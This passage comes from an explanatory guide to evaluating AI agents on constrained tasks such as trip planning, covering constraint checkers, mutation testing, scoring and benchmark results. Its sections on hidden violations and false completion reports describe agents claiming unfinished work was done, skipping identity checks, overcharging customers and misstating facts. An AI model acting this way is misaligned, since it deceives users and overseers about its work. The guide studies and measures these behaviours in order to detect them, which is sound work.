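- **Forbidden step:** an action was impossible in the state where the agent tried it. This accounted for 89% of failed plans offline and 84% of failed runs online.
- **Goal not reached:** every action was possible, but the final state was not a goal state.
- **Timeout:** an online agent used up its tool calls before finishing.
- **False refusal:** the system declared a solvable task impossible, which almost never happened.

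Offline, there was also a label for output that the validator could not read as a plan, which applied to 1.3% of the runs.

A developer can learn more from these labels than from a success rate. For example, one agent design added a *critic*, a second call to the same model that approved or rejected each action. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of runs without a forbidden step rose from 20% to 30%, but the share that reached the goal fell from 7.5% to zero. Across all four models, timeouts rose from 0.6% to 15% of runs, because every rejected action used up a call.

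The labels probably undercount wrong goals. A plan with an impossible step was labeled "forbidden step" even if it was also heading for the wrong final state, and an online run stopped before anyone could see where it would end. An evaluator who wants to know how often agents misunderstand the goal should record both faults when a plan has both.

The difference between 77.5% and 40% is large enough to take seriously, even though the study ran each combination of model and method only once per task. However, ending a run after one impossible action is harsh on online agents, some of which might have recovered if the tool had returned an error instead.

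### Successes that conceal violations

In *τ-bench*, an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The benchmark measures success mainly by comparing the final database with the expected one. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined how agents had reached the right result. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task.

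For every run, they asked six yes-or-no questions. Did the agent's actions follow company policy? Did it describe the policy correctly? Did it do what it claimed to have done? Did it report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer their questions? If U is 1 for a success on τ-bench and 0 for a failure, and I₁ to I₆ are 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the stricter score is

U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆

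A single "no" therefore turns a success into a failure. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes failed this test, depending on the model and the domain. In the shop tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, Kimi's from 61% to 27% and Mistral's from 68% to 16%, which put Kimi ahead of Mistral.

GPT-5 answered the six questions, including for its own runs. To check its verdicts, the researchers read the transcripts of all 131 airline successes that it had flagged. They confirmed violations in 30 of 32 GPT-5 runs, 34 of 36 Kimi runs and 60 of 63 Mistral runs. This is good evidence that the flags were mostly right. But the researchers did not do the same for successes that GPT-5 had passed, so they can't say how many violations it missed. If it judged its own runs too leniently, its 27% figure is too low.

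The manual check also revealed faults in the benchmark. In one task, a simulated customer wanted to cancel or change a ticket, which the rules did not allow. GPT-5 refused, found her a new flight that the rules did allow, and quoted a price of $186. She agreed but ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 had no chance to book the flight. The run counted as a success only because GPT-5 never made the booking, which would have changed the database and caused τ-bench to score the run as a failure.

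The written conditions for that task required only that the agent not cancel or change the old reservation, and a new booking would have met them. The database comparison was stricter than the conditions because whoever designed the task had not thought of this solution. An evaluator who compared each plan for the trip to India with a single reference itinerary could likewise reject a valid plan. Testing the plan against the table allows solutions that the evaluator did not think of.

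### Which violations matter to the user

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, found an even higher rate of hidden violations. Their tool, AgentPex, uses language models to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check its trajectory against them. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had a perfect score.

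Most of these violations were probably harmless. In 449 of the 723 violations across all the Claude runs, successful or not, Claude wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. The instructions forbade this, but a customer would hardly notice. In another 11, Claude did arithmetic itself when it should have used a calculator, as when it correctly added $248 and $259. That matters only if the result is wrong, which an evaluator can check by redoing the arithmetic.

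Others are more serious. Claude failed 30 times to check that a change had gone through. If a cancellation had failed, for example, the customer would be left with an unwanted ticket. OpenAI's o4-mini changed an account without a required identity check in seven cases. The right person may have made each request, but skipping the check could let someone else change a customer's account.

The violations that Cao and colleagues found also vary. Kimi told a customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. In a Mistral run, the agent charged a customer $209 after the customer had agreed to pay $69. Both runs counted as successes on τ-bench, though the errors would matter a great deal to the customers.

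In a GPT-5 run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but still described her as Gold when it transferred her to a human colleague. She might have gained from this at the airline's expense. The airline has good reason to care about such errors, but they are weak evidence of whether the agent served the user.

An evaluator working for the traveler could ask whether a violation changed what the traveler got, paid or had agreed to, or gave them false information that they might act on. If so, the run should not count as a success. Skipped safety checks should also count against the agent, even if nothing went wrong. The evaluator can record the remaining violations separately. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not account for severity, so its drop from 68% to 16% for Mistral includes violations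 that may not have harmed a customer.

### False reports of completion

An agent makes a false report of completion when it claims to have finished something it hasn't. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports that the tests pass after its test program crashes. Such a report can do more harm than the failure itself, because the user has no reason to look further.

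The rate varies widely with the setting and with what researchers count:

| Source | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advani | Failed customer-service runs, eight model families | 36% ended with a false claim of success |
| Smyth and colleagues | Reviews that left at least one file unread, 12 models | 53% claimed to be complete, and another 27% did not mention the gap |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes in which a programmer objected | 23% involved a false account of the agent's work |

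Advani's average combines very different rates across models and domains. GPT-5.2 made a false claim in 13% of its failed runs and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. False claims made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The customer's ability to check may have discouraged false claims, but it is hard to be sure from only one such domain.

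Smyth and colleagues studied much newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and more capable models were no more honest about the gaps. The researchers set an easy standard, counting a file as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. But they designed the tasks to be long and demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so the rates are too high to apply to agents' work in general.

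Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

The newest models still make false claims, though perhaps less often. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where models write code to control a robot, GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 3 of 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 failed attempts with one harness and 11 of 41 with another. In *Empty Commitments* (2026), four open-weight models received requests they had no tools to carry out. In 8.7% of responses, they claimed to have done something they had not done, and in another 37.2% they promised something they could not deliver.

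Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may lead agents to claim they finished work when they didn't. A model learns from scores given to its work, and a grader who sees only the final message may prefer a confident report to one that admits a gap. Claiming to have finished a long task is also much easier than finishing it. OpenAI similarly attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

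Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always finished them and never had to learn the difference between doing the work and reporting it done. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Circumstances during the run can also affect whether an agent reports completion accurately. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The task was no closer to being finished, but the agent may have treated handing over the step as completing it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that agents in simulated environments sometimes reported success without having made any progress. They may have misjudged the situation or reported success just to end the run. Some agents also failed to report success when they had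 reached the goal. InternVL3.5-38B reached it in 399 runs but didn't report it in 201 of them.

Recounting from the final state catches many of these errors. For example, the agent that had to assign 50 people to 30 hotel rooms reported that it was done. To check this, the evaluator looks up each name from the original request in the finished room assignments and counts the people who have exactly one room. The evaluator takes the names from the request because the agent may have lost some from its own list. If only 40 people have exactly one room, the agent's report is false.

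Counting rows in the agent's table would be less reliable, because it could have 50 rows even if ten people appear twice and ten others have nowhere to sleep. For the trip to India, the completeness test in the table similarly counts nights instead of people. If the agent was supposed to make the bookings, the evaluator should count them in the hotels' and airlines' records.

Sometimes the final state doesn't show how much of the work the agent did. For example, a review of 50 documents may look the same whether the agent read all of them or only 40. The evaluator can instead use the trajectory to count the files the agent opened, as Smyth and colleagues did, though the agent may still have missed what was in them.

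## Building a constraint checker and testing it

Code can test most rows of the trip table with a lookup, a comparison or a sum. But it can't reliably read an itinerary written in prose, and a few conditions call for judgment, so evaluators often combine code with language models and people. Any of these is a *checker* if it decides whether a plan meets a condition.

Checking a written itinerary takes four steps:

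1. Extract the plan into a fixed structure.
2. Look up every named item in the source data.
3. Run one test for each condition.
4. Record the evidence for each verdict.

The first step is to convert the itinerary into a list of items, each with a type, name, place, start, end and price. For example, "Three nights at the Lotus in Delhi from the 5th" becomes a hotel stay with check-in on January 5 and check-out on January 8. If the plan gives no price, the field should stay empty, because a guessed price could let an incomplete plan pass the budget test. It also helps to store the sentence each item came from.

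The second step is to find the record for each item. Names alone are unreliable, since two cities may each have a Lotus hotel and one hotel's name may be spelled several ways. The planning system in *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) uses approximate name matching to avoid choosing the same venue twice, but duplicates remained where the names varied too much to match. Qi and colleagues match a hotel on its name and city, and a flight on its number, route and schedule. Identification numbers are safer still, where the source has them.

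When a lookup finds nothing in a closed database like TREK's, the item doesn't exist, but a live booking site may be incomplete or offline. The checker therefore needs a third verdict, "unknown", besides "pass" and "fail", and somebody has to resolve the unknowns by hand.

The evidence for a verdict is whatever another person would need to confirm it. For the length of the trip, that could be "left January 4, returned January 18, 14 nights". For a flight or a room, the evidence should include the record and when it was looked up, because prices and availability change.

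### Three tests for the trip

The test for length follows the definition in the table, 13 to 15 nights away from San Francisco:

```
TEST length_of_stay(plan)
  out  = date the first flight leaves San Francisco
  back = date the last flight lands in San Francisco
  if out or back is missing: return FAIL, "flight missing"
  nights = back - out
  if nights is from 13 to 15: return PASS, nights
  return FAIL, nights
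```

Both dates are in San Francisco time. The Vietnam itinerary would pass this test, which is why the destination has its own row.

A vague rule for counting days can make the checker reject good plans. In Natural Plan, a planning benchmark from Google, the answer key counts a travel day toward both cities. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only toward the departure city and lost marks, even though that reading is reasonable.

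The second test looks for items that overlap in time:

```
TEST no_overlaps(plan)
  items = flights, trains and visits, sorted by start time
  latest = first item
  conflicts = empty list
  for each later item:
      if item.start < latest.end: add (latest, item) to conflicts
      if item.end > latest.end: latest = item
  if conflicts is empty: return PASS
  return FAIL, conflicts
```

Hotel stays are not in the list, because the traveler can visit a museum while checked in at a hotel. All times have to be in one time zone. A flight that leaves Delhi at 02:30 in January and lands in San Francisco at 05:00 the same day takes 16 hours, but subtracting the local times gives two and a half.

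The variable `latest` holds whichever item checked so far ends last. Suppose a plan has a tour from 9:00 to 18:00, a museum visit from 10:00 to 11:00 and a cooking class from 12:00 to 13:00. A test that compared only neighboring items would catch the museum visit's overlap with the tour but miss the cooking class's.

A plan can pass the overlap test and still be impossible to follow. A flight that lands at 18:00 doesn't overlap with a train that leaves from across the city at 18:40, but 40 minutes may be too short to reach the station. The test for connections therefore adds the transfer time to `latest.end` before comparing the times. Qi and colleagues use a minimum door-to-door travel time as the transfer time. They also give agents a tool that does the same calculation, so that no agent fails because of a rule it couldn't look up.

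The third test checks that a flight exists:

```
TEST flight_exists(flight)
  rows = timetable entries for flight.number on flight.date
  if the timetable did not respond: return UNKNOWN
  if rows is empty: return FAIL, "no such flight that day"
  for each row in rows:
      if airports and times match: return PASS, row
  return FAIL, "route or times differ", rows
```

A test for the flight number alone would pass a plan that lists a real number for the wrong route. The loop is needed because an airline may use one number for several legs. A flight that passes this check may still be full, so availability needs its own test.

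### How extraction can hide a failure

In DEEPPLANNING, Zhang and colleagues use a language model to extract each travel plan and code to score it. The code scores only what the model extracted, so an extraction error can make the score wrong even when the code is correct.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports an audit of this step. One agent put several drafts of a plan into a single answer 25% of the time, and another did so 1% of the time. The researchers gave 20 such answers to four converter models, including the benchmark's default. Each model picked one draft in all 20 cases and didn't indicate that there were others.

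Suppose an agent gives the traveler two itineraries, one for $4,900 and one for $5,300, without saying which to follow. The traveler doesn't have a finished plan, but if the converter keeps only the first itinerary, the code will score it as though the agent had chosen it.

GPT-6 Astra kept every draft in 11 of the 20 cases and picked one in only 3, but it cost 64 times as much as the default converter. The researchers read 19 answers on which the two converters disagreed and found Astra's version faithful in 18. Unfaithful conversion raised the benchmark's composite score by about 0.025 on average and by 0.09 on the five hardest answers (the score runs from 0 to 1).

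An error of 0.025 matters here because the error differs between agents. It grows with the share of answers that contain several drafts, so it favors agents that often fail to settle on one plan. It could reverse the order of two agents with similar scores.

Tian and colleagues traced the problem to the converter's instructions, which contained no rules and gave examples in which the plan had been rewritten. They added a short list of rules and tested the converter on the five hardest answers, using 23 details they had established by hand. The default converter got 20 right, up from 7–9, and GPT-5.6 Terra got all 23. The eleven other converters they had tried before this change got at most 13. Better instructions therefore helped more than switching to most other models.

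For the trip to India, the rules could require the converter to copy the plan without correcting it, leave missing fields empty, keep every draft and flag any answer with more than one draft. An evaluator could also avoid conversion by requiring the agent to submit a structured plan, as Qi and colleagues do. The agent might then give the checker one plan and describe a different one to the traveler, so the evaluator should compare the two.

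### Code, language models and people

Each kind of checker suits different conditions:

| Checker | What it can decide | Cost | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Anything with an exact rule and reliable data, such as dates and totals | Slow to write, almost free to run | Repeats any mistake in its rules, and fails on names or formats nobody expected |
| Language model | Conditions that depend on reading, such as whether reviews describe a hotel as quiet | A fee for each plan | Misses violations, reports false ones, and gives different verdicts depending on the model and prompt |
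| Person | The same, and whether the plan makes sense for this traveler | Minutes or more for each plan | Approves plausible plans, and may disagree with other people |

Code should test every condition it can, but it often can't test them all. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) asked models to write research proposals under fixed constraints. He wrote all 234 hard constraints so that a reader could check them from the proposal, but his code covered only 104. A language model therefore had to judge the proposals, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored most of them.

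The judge missed most of the violations that people found. Human raters found at least one violation in 30 of 109 proposals, and the judge gave a low score to only 5 of those 30. It also gave a low score to 2 of the other 79. Its low scores were therefore usually right, but about a quarter of the proposals it cleared contained a violation.

A stricter cutoff would have caught more, but the judge was also lenient about individual constraints. Of the 486 constraints that both people and the judge assessed, people marked 27 as violated and the judge marked none. Including constraints that were stretched but not violated, people marked 61 and the judge marked 26. The choice of judge also mattered, since GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals about half a point lower than Opus on a scale from 0 to 4.

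High agreement between two checkers can hide this kind of leniency. Kruthof found that code and a model judge agreed on 96.3% of 2,981 comparisons, but the kappa statistic, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.16. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 95.6% agreement, because nearly every item passed.

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, got almost the opposite result. They asked four models whether an answer followed one named constraint, such as a ban on pronouns. The models caught 98–99% of the answers written to break the constraint, but also rejected 9–15% of those written to follow it. Some of those rejections may have been correct, because the researchers checked only a subset of the answers by hand.

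These figures probably overstate how reliable the judges are. Canaverde and colleagues discarded constraints on which three models often disagreed, then tested those three models and one more. The violations were also deliberate, which probably made them more obvious than the unintended ones that build up as a model improves a long proposal. An agent's overspending will usually look more like the unintended kind, with a few small costs missing from the total.

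Giving a judge model a list of the rules still seems to help. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, planted defects in records of agents' work, such as an approved investment of 56% of a portfolio when the cap was 35%. In one test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5 found about 30% of the target violations. When the instructions named the rule to check, they found 83% and 93%, respectively. Xue did not report how many false alarms this caused.

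False alarms were a serious problem in Xue's main experiment, which used 100 cases, each in three versions with zero, one or two planted defects. DeepSeek reported problems in 98 of the 100 clean records and GLM in 45. A developer who measured only how many planted defects each model found would have preferred DeepSeek, even though its warnings were almost useless for telling whether a record was sound.

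A second defect also made the first harder to find. DeepSeek found the original violation in 92 of 100 records when it was the only defect and in 81 when there was another. For GLM, the number fell from 78 to 37. GLM usually reported one of the two defects, which is enough to reject a plan but not to tell a developer everything that needs fixing.

Judges do better when they only have to decide whether an agent completed a task. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on 931 recordings of agents operating phones. The best judge agreed with the final human label in 90.9% of cases, while pairs of human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. Switching models while keeping the same judging method changed accuracy by 6–11 percentage points. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), researchers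 agreed with a model judge on 43 of 50 final results and 41 of 50 checks of individual steps.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* raises a more basic objection, that a judge unable to solve a planning task may also be unable to recognize a correct solution. This seems too strong for conditions such as the length of a trip, since counting the nights in a plan is much easier than making the plan. The objection is stronger when an agent claims that no affordable trip exists, because the judge might have to search for one itself.

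Code and models can also divide the checking. In *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), where agents plan trips for groups, code runs nine tests of whether an itinerary is feasible. A model judge, instructed to ignore feasibility, rates things like how the agent handled conflicts between travelers. GPT-5.1 received 85.2 out of 100 from the judge, but only 1% of its plans passed all nine tests. The two results measure different things, and anyone who saw only the judge's score could easily assume the plans were usable.

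People don't reliably catch flawed plans either. In the experiment by He and colleagues, three of the six tasks came with a correct plan and three with a flawed one. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. When they couldn't edit the plan, 81–97% trusted each correct one, but only 3–21% distrusted each flawed one.

One flawed plan put two currency trades into a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it bought the euros but never sold the dollars. Participants had learned about this limit in a tutorial, but it is still an unusual flaw to look for. All the flawed plans were also for the tasks that people considered riskier, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the flaws from that of the tasks. It also doesn't show how many people would notice a plan that was $300 over budget.

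Letting people edit the plans raised the currency plan's average quality score from 2.0 to about 2.4 out of 5, but lowered the scores of the three correct plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

The travel task in the same study was a week in Japan with a list of sights, a fixed day for one of them and a limit on hotel prices. The plan was correct, but the agent, which ran on the old GPT-3.5-turbo, often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could approve or change each action, 22–23% of the trips were right, compared with 3–6% when they couldn't. Most people still let a wrong itinerary through, even though they could compare it with the request.

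Kruthof's raters had to label every constraint separately, and they found violations that the model judge missed. The two studies are too different to prove that a list makes people more careful. Still, asking a reviewer for a verdict on each row of the table of conditions is probably better than asking whether the plan looks good.

### Testing the checker

An evaluator can test a checker by planting faults in plans and counting how many the checker finds. Programmers have long used this method, called *mutation testing*, to find out whether their tests would catch a bug.

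Testing a checker starts with a reference plan that meets every condition, which the checker must pass. Qi and colleagues provide one for each solvable task in TREK and a correct refusal for each infeasible task, and all 800 references get a perfect score. Fifteen annotators rated the itineraries 4.25 out of 5 for realism on average. The perfect scores show that full marks are possible, but not that the checker catches bad plans, since a checker that passed everything would give the same result.

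The next step is to copy the reference plan several times and plant one violation in each copy:

| Condition | Change to the reference plan |
|---|---|
| Length | Return two days later, after 16 nights, with a room for the extra nights |
| Completeness | Delete one hotel night |
| Total cost | Raise a room price until the total is $5,001 |
| Existing flight | Change one digit of the flight number |
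| Connections | Take a train that leaves 40 minutes after the flight lands across the city |
| One finished plan | Add a second draft with different hotels |

The checker must reject every copy of the plan that contains a planted violation, and it must do so because of that violation. Violations just past the limit are the most useful, because even a poor checker might catch a $9,000 trip that is far over budget.

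Planting one violation can easily create another. For example, moving the return flight without adding a room breaks both the completeness and length conditions. In an early version of Xue's experiment, one change broke two rules but the answer key listed only one, so a model that correctly reported the other lost marks. In the later version, the test set included a case only if two separately written programs found exactly the violations in the key.

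The checker must also pass correct plans in unusual forms, or agents will lose marks unfairly. One plan might give prices in rupees, call Mumbai "Bombay" or replace a hotel night with a sleeper train. Another might cost exactly $5,000, the full budget.

Finally, the evaluator should run a second checker on real plans and read every plan on which the two disagree. The second checker could be a language model that answers a separate question about each condition. Reading some of the plans on which they agree is also worthwhile, because two checkers can make the same mistake. The four converters that Tian and colleagues tested all hid the extra drafts, so comparing the converters' outputs might not have revealed the problem.

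Suppose the evaluator plants 50 violations and the checker catches 46. It has missed 4, or 8%. If it never rejects a valid plan, its reported pass rate r depends on the true share of valid plans v and the miss rate m:

r = v + (1 − v) × m

Solving for v gives

v = (r − m) / (1 − m)

The checker wrongly passes 8% of invalid plans, so an agent that never produced a valid plan would still score 8%. If the checker passes 60% of an agent's plans, the true share of valid plans is about (0.60 − 0.08) / 0.92, or 56.5%. The correction matters much more for a weak agent. If the checker passes 10% of its plans, only about 2% of them are valid, and most of the plans that passed are invalid.

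Fifty violations are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 19%, so the true share behind the reported 60% could be anywhere from 51% to 59%. That range doesn't account for chance in the choice of tasks, which adds further uncertainty.

The checker may also reject some valid plans. If it rejects a share f of them, the formula becomes

v = (r − m) / (1 − m − f)

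With f at 5%, the true share would be 59.8%, almost the same as the reported 60%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the total, but the checker would still give the wrong verdict on some plans.

The correction assumes that the checker misses real violations as often as planted ones. Real violations may be subtler, which would make the true share lower. But a bad plan often breaks several conditions, and the checker needs to catch only one to reject the plan.

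The evaluator should also look at which violations the checker missed. If all four were overlapping times, and the set contained only eight of those, the checker missed half the overlaps. In that case, fixing the overlap test makes more sense than correcting the pass rate. The evaluator should then plant new violations, since the repaired code may work only on the old ones.

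## Scoring the whole plan and finding the cause of a failure

A checker returns a separate verdict for each condition, so the evaluator still has to combine them. Suppose there are N plans, and plan i meets mᵢ of the nᵢ constraints that apply to it. The *per-constraint score* is the share of all constraints met:

per-constraint score = (m₁ + … + m_N) / (n₁ + … + n_N)

The *whole-plan pass rate* is the share of plans that meet every constraint:

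whole-plan pass rate = (number of plans with mᵢ = nᵢ) / N

Suppose ten plans have ten constraints each, and every plan breaks exactly one. The plans meet 90 of 100 constraints, so the per-constraint score is 90%, but the whole-plan pass rate is 0%. If all ten violations were in the same plan, both scores would be 90%. A per-constraint score of 90% is therefore a very poor guide to how many plans are usable.

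If an agent met each of twenty constraints 95% of the time, independently of the others, about 36% of its plans (0.95²⁰) would meet all twenty. For 90% of its plans to pass, it would have to meet each constraint about 99.5% of the time. The trip to India has eight hard conditions, so at 95% each, about 66% of the plans would pass.

Constraints are seldom independent in practice. An agent that gets the dates wrong may break the conditions on length, availability and connections in the same plan, which leaves a higher pass rate than if those failures were spread across several plans. Competing constraints can lower the pass rate, as when a cheaper flight keeps the plan within budget but lands too late for the train.

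For the trip to India, the whole-plan pass rate should count only the hard conditions, leaving the soft ones for ranking the plans that pass.

### From TravelPlanner to DEEPPLANNING

In TravelPlanner (2024), an agent searches six databases and writes an itinerary of several days. An agent running GPT-4 met all the constraints in only 0.6% of its plans. Later systems have scored higher. *HiMAP-Travel* reports 35.00% for one built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 52.65% for its own, which uses the small model Qwen3-8B. The HiMAP-Travel system gives each day of the trip to a separate agent and keeps the spending in a shared record.

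Zhang and colleagues released the DEEPPLANNING benchmark in January 2026. It has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks, and every task has exactly one best solution. In the travel tasks, the agent has nine search tools and about 7,700 database records per task, and must return a minute-by-minute schedule for two to seven days with itemized costs. In the shopping tasks, the agent fills a cart, and the cheapest choice may depend on how coupons combine.

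After a language model has converted the itinerary, code runs 21 common-sense checks in eight groups:

- a consistent route
- only places and services from the database
- a complete itinerary structure
- feasible times
- opening hours
- reasonable visit lengths
- correct cost calculations
- enough variety

A plan earns one eighth of the common-sense score for each group of checks it passes in full. The personalized score is 1 if the plan meets every requirement in the request, and 0 otherwise. The composite score is the average of the two, and a plan is fully correct only if both are perfect.

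This formula penalizes mistakes very unevenly. Failing one common-sense group lowers a plan's composite score by a sixteenth, while missing one user requirement lowers it by half. An impossible connection could therefore lower the score much less than a hotel without the requested washing machine. *HYPERMCTS* (Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues, 2026) shows an itinerary that scored 93.8% but failed because it visited the same attraction twice.

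GPT-5.2 had the best composite score in the original tests, 85.8, but only 35.0% of its travel plans were fully correct. Independent mistakes would produce a similar gap. GPT-5.2 averaged 88.5% across the eight common-sense groups and met all the user's requirements in 83.3% of its plans. If it had passed each group at that average rate, and all its failures were independent, about 31% of its plans would have been fully correct.

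In the March 2026 update to Zhang and colleagues' leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 had a composite score of 83.2, lower than GPT-5.2's, but 61.5% of its travel plans were fully correct. Its mistakes were concentrated in fewer plans. Based on the published averages, each of Claude's failed plans failed about 2.9 common-sense groups on average, compared with 1.4 for GPT-5.2. A developer choosing between the two by composite score would have picked GPT-5.2, even though Claude produced a fully correct plan nearly twice as often.

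The same update corrected some errors in the answer key for the shopping tasks. GPT-5.2's share of fully correct carts rose from 54.2% to 61.4%, compared with 56.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the agent's apparent failures were therefore probably caused by errors in the answer key.

Claude had the highest score on the travel tasks in March, at 61.5%, and Xiao and colleagues were still using Opus 4.6 as a reference point in September. Much newer models have come out since, so that score probably understates what agents can do now.

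### TREK and needs that nobody states

The TREK benchmark appeared in July 2026. Qi and colleagues score each response on up to nine dimensions, depending on which ones apply to the task:

- **Explicit requests:** the plan includes everything the traveler named and covers every day and night.
- **Unstated needs:** the bookings have facilities suited to the type of traveler.
- **Cities, two dimensions:** the plan has bookings in every destination, with separate scores for trips to one city and to several.
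- **Budget:** the total is within the limit.
- **Truthfulness:** every flight, hotel, attraction and car is in the database.
- **Opening hours:** each visit fits within them.
- **Travel time:** the traveler can get from each item to the next on the same day.
- **Refusal:** the agent names the correct reason when a task is infeasible.

A task counts as perfect only if the agent gets full marks on every applicable dimension. GPT-5.6 managed this on 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks. The next best agent, Kimi-K2.5, managed 17.1%, and the median of the 15 agents was 6.6%. Accepting 0.95 instead of 1 on every dimension changed each agent's count of perfect tasks by at most one.

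Unstated needs were the main obstacle. GPT-5.6 met them on 46.3% of the tasks where they applied and passed each of the other dimensions at least 86.7% of the time. Even if all 120 tasks without a traveler label were solvable, unstated needs would have played a part in about three quarters of its failures. Its overall score of 46.2% depends heavily on the lists of facilities that Qi and colleagues assigned to each type of traveler. Someone who disagrees with those lists should look at the separate dimensions before concluding that most of its itineraries were unusable.

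The weaker agents had more basic problems. Nova Pro missed an explicit request or left the itinerary incomplete on 78.2% of tasks. Failure rates for travel time ranged from 13.3% to 93.8%, the widest spread of any dimension.

Qi and colleagues argue that every shortfall is the agent's fault, because each task has a reference answer with a perfect score. But they limited agents to 15 paid tool calls, while DEEPPLANNING allows 400, and GPT-5.2 used about 224 per travel task there. A reference itinerary proves that a perfect plan exists, but an agent may not be able to find one in 15 calls.

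If a problem states everything the agent needs, the newest models can satisfy many conditions at once. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) contains 1,000 planning problems in Bangla. In one, a student has to spend 10 minutes printing an admit card at a shop that opens at 8:00, then travel for 25 minutes to an exam. She can make it if the gate closes at 8:45, but not if it closes at 8:30. Although 400 of the problems involve more than 20 constraints and supporting facts, GPT-6.1 Sol gave exactly the right answer to 98.7% of the full set, even at a low reasoning setting. The low scores on travel benchmarks therefore probably come more from difficulty finding information and guessing what users need than from a general inability to combine constraints.

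There is still a gap between partial and complete success on longer work. GPT-6 Astra scored 28.0 on the 30 software tasks in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, although its runs got 82.2% of the way to a complete solution on average.

### When partial credit is useful

Agents that never produce a fully correct plan all get a whole-plan pass rate of zero, even if some come closer than others. In the original DEEPPLANNING results, neither Seed-1.8 nor Kimi-K2-Thinking produced a fully correct travel plan, but Seed-1.8 had a composite score of 50.1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking had 38.9. A developer working on either model would need the partial scores to see whether a change had helped.

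Partial credit also makes sense if a person will repair the plan, provided the score reflects the work that remains. In the India itinerary, a missing hotel night and a flight to the wrong city each break one constraint, but adding the night takes a few minutes, while replacing the flight may mean starting again.

It also helps to score omissions and harmful actions separately. In *MA-Bench* (2026), models write planning briefs for crises. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest wrong moves, 3.1 per brief, but ranked fifth on how much of the required content it covered. Astra might suit someone who will act on a brief immediately, but a model that covers more might be better if someone will review every brief first.

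Developers often use partial scores as rewards in training, because an agent that never succeeds would otherwise have no signal to learn from. These scores can be too high. In an example from an early version of *HiMAP-Travel*, a trip for four people cost $9,358.90 on a budget of $5,500 and still got 60 out of 100 for hard constraints. It got 90 for accommodation, even though the rooms held only two people.

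*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found signs that such leniency weakens training. The researchers trained a model on 300 planning problems, most of which had a clearly defined best answer. Its whole-plan pass rate on TravelPlanner rose from 28.9% to 46.9%. Its average score on three tests of following general instructions rose by 7.1 points, compared with 0.75 for a model trained on problems that more often had several acceptable answers. The researchers suspect that rewards for partly correct plans taught the second model to satisfy individual requirements without fitting them together. They didn't test that explanation separately from the other differences between the two sets of problems.

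A strict score can also fail a plan that the user would accept. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to choose between travel plans on behalf of a described traveler. One plan met the request, and the other broke a stated preference but made up for it with something the traveler valued, for example by choosing lower-rated restaurants where meals were much cheaper. In every scenario of this kind, most participants chose the second plan. When the compensation was something the traveler didn't care about, most chose the plan that met the request.

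In a related test with simulated users, the same planner found an acceptable plan for 55% of travel tasks when the request included one such trade-off and 12% when it did not. The researchers chose tasks where a worthwhile trade-off existed, so the improvement would be smaller on ordinary requests. Still, a preference the traveler would trade away belongs among the soft constraints. The simulated users also had conditions they would not trade for anything, and the $5,000 limit is that kind of condition.

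### Five causes of a broken constraint

A score shows how often plans fail, but a developer also needs to know why. The same violation can have different causes, and the trajectory usually helps to tell them apart:

| Cause | Example from the trip to India | Sign in the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never took up the constraint | It never considers whether the traveler needs a visa | No step mentions or tests the condition |
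| It made a mistake in arithmetic or assignment | It reports $4,900, but the items add up to $5,200 | The inputs are right and the result is wrong |
| It lost track of the state | It drops a hotel in Jaipur, then plans two days around it | A later step contradicts an earlier one |
| Its choices were good separately but failed together | The flights, hotels and tours are all good value but cost $5,400 | Each choice passes its own test, and no step tests the combination |
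| It gave up the constraint to reach the goal | It finds nothing under $5,000 and books a trip for $5,600 | It mentions the limit before breaking it |

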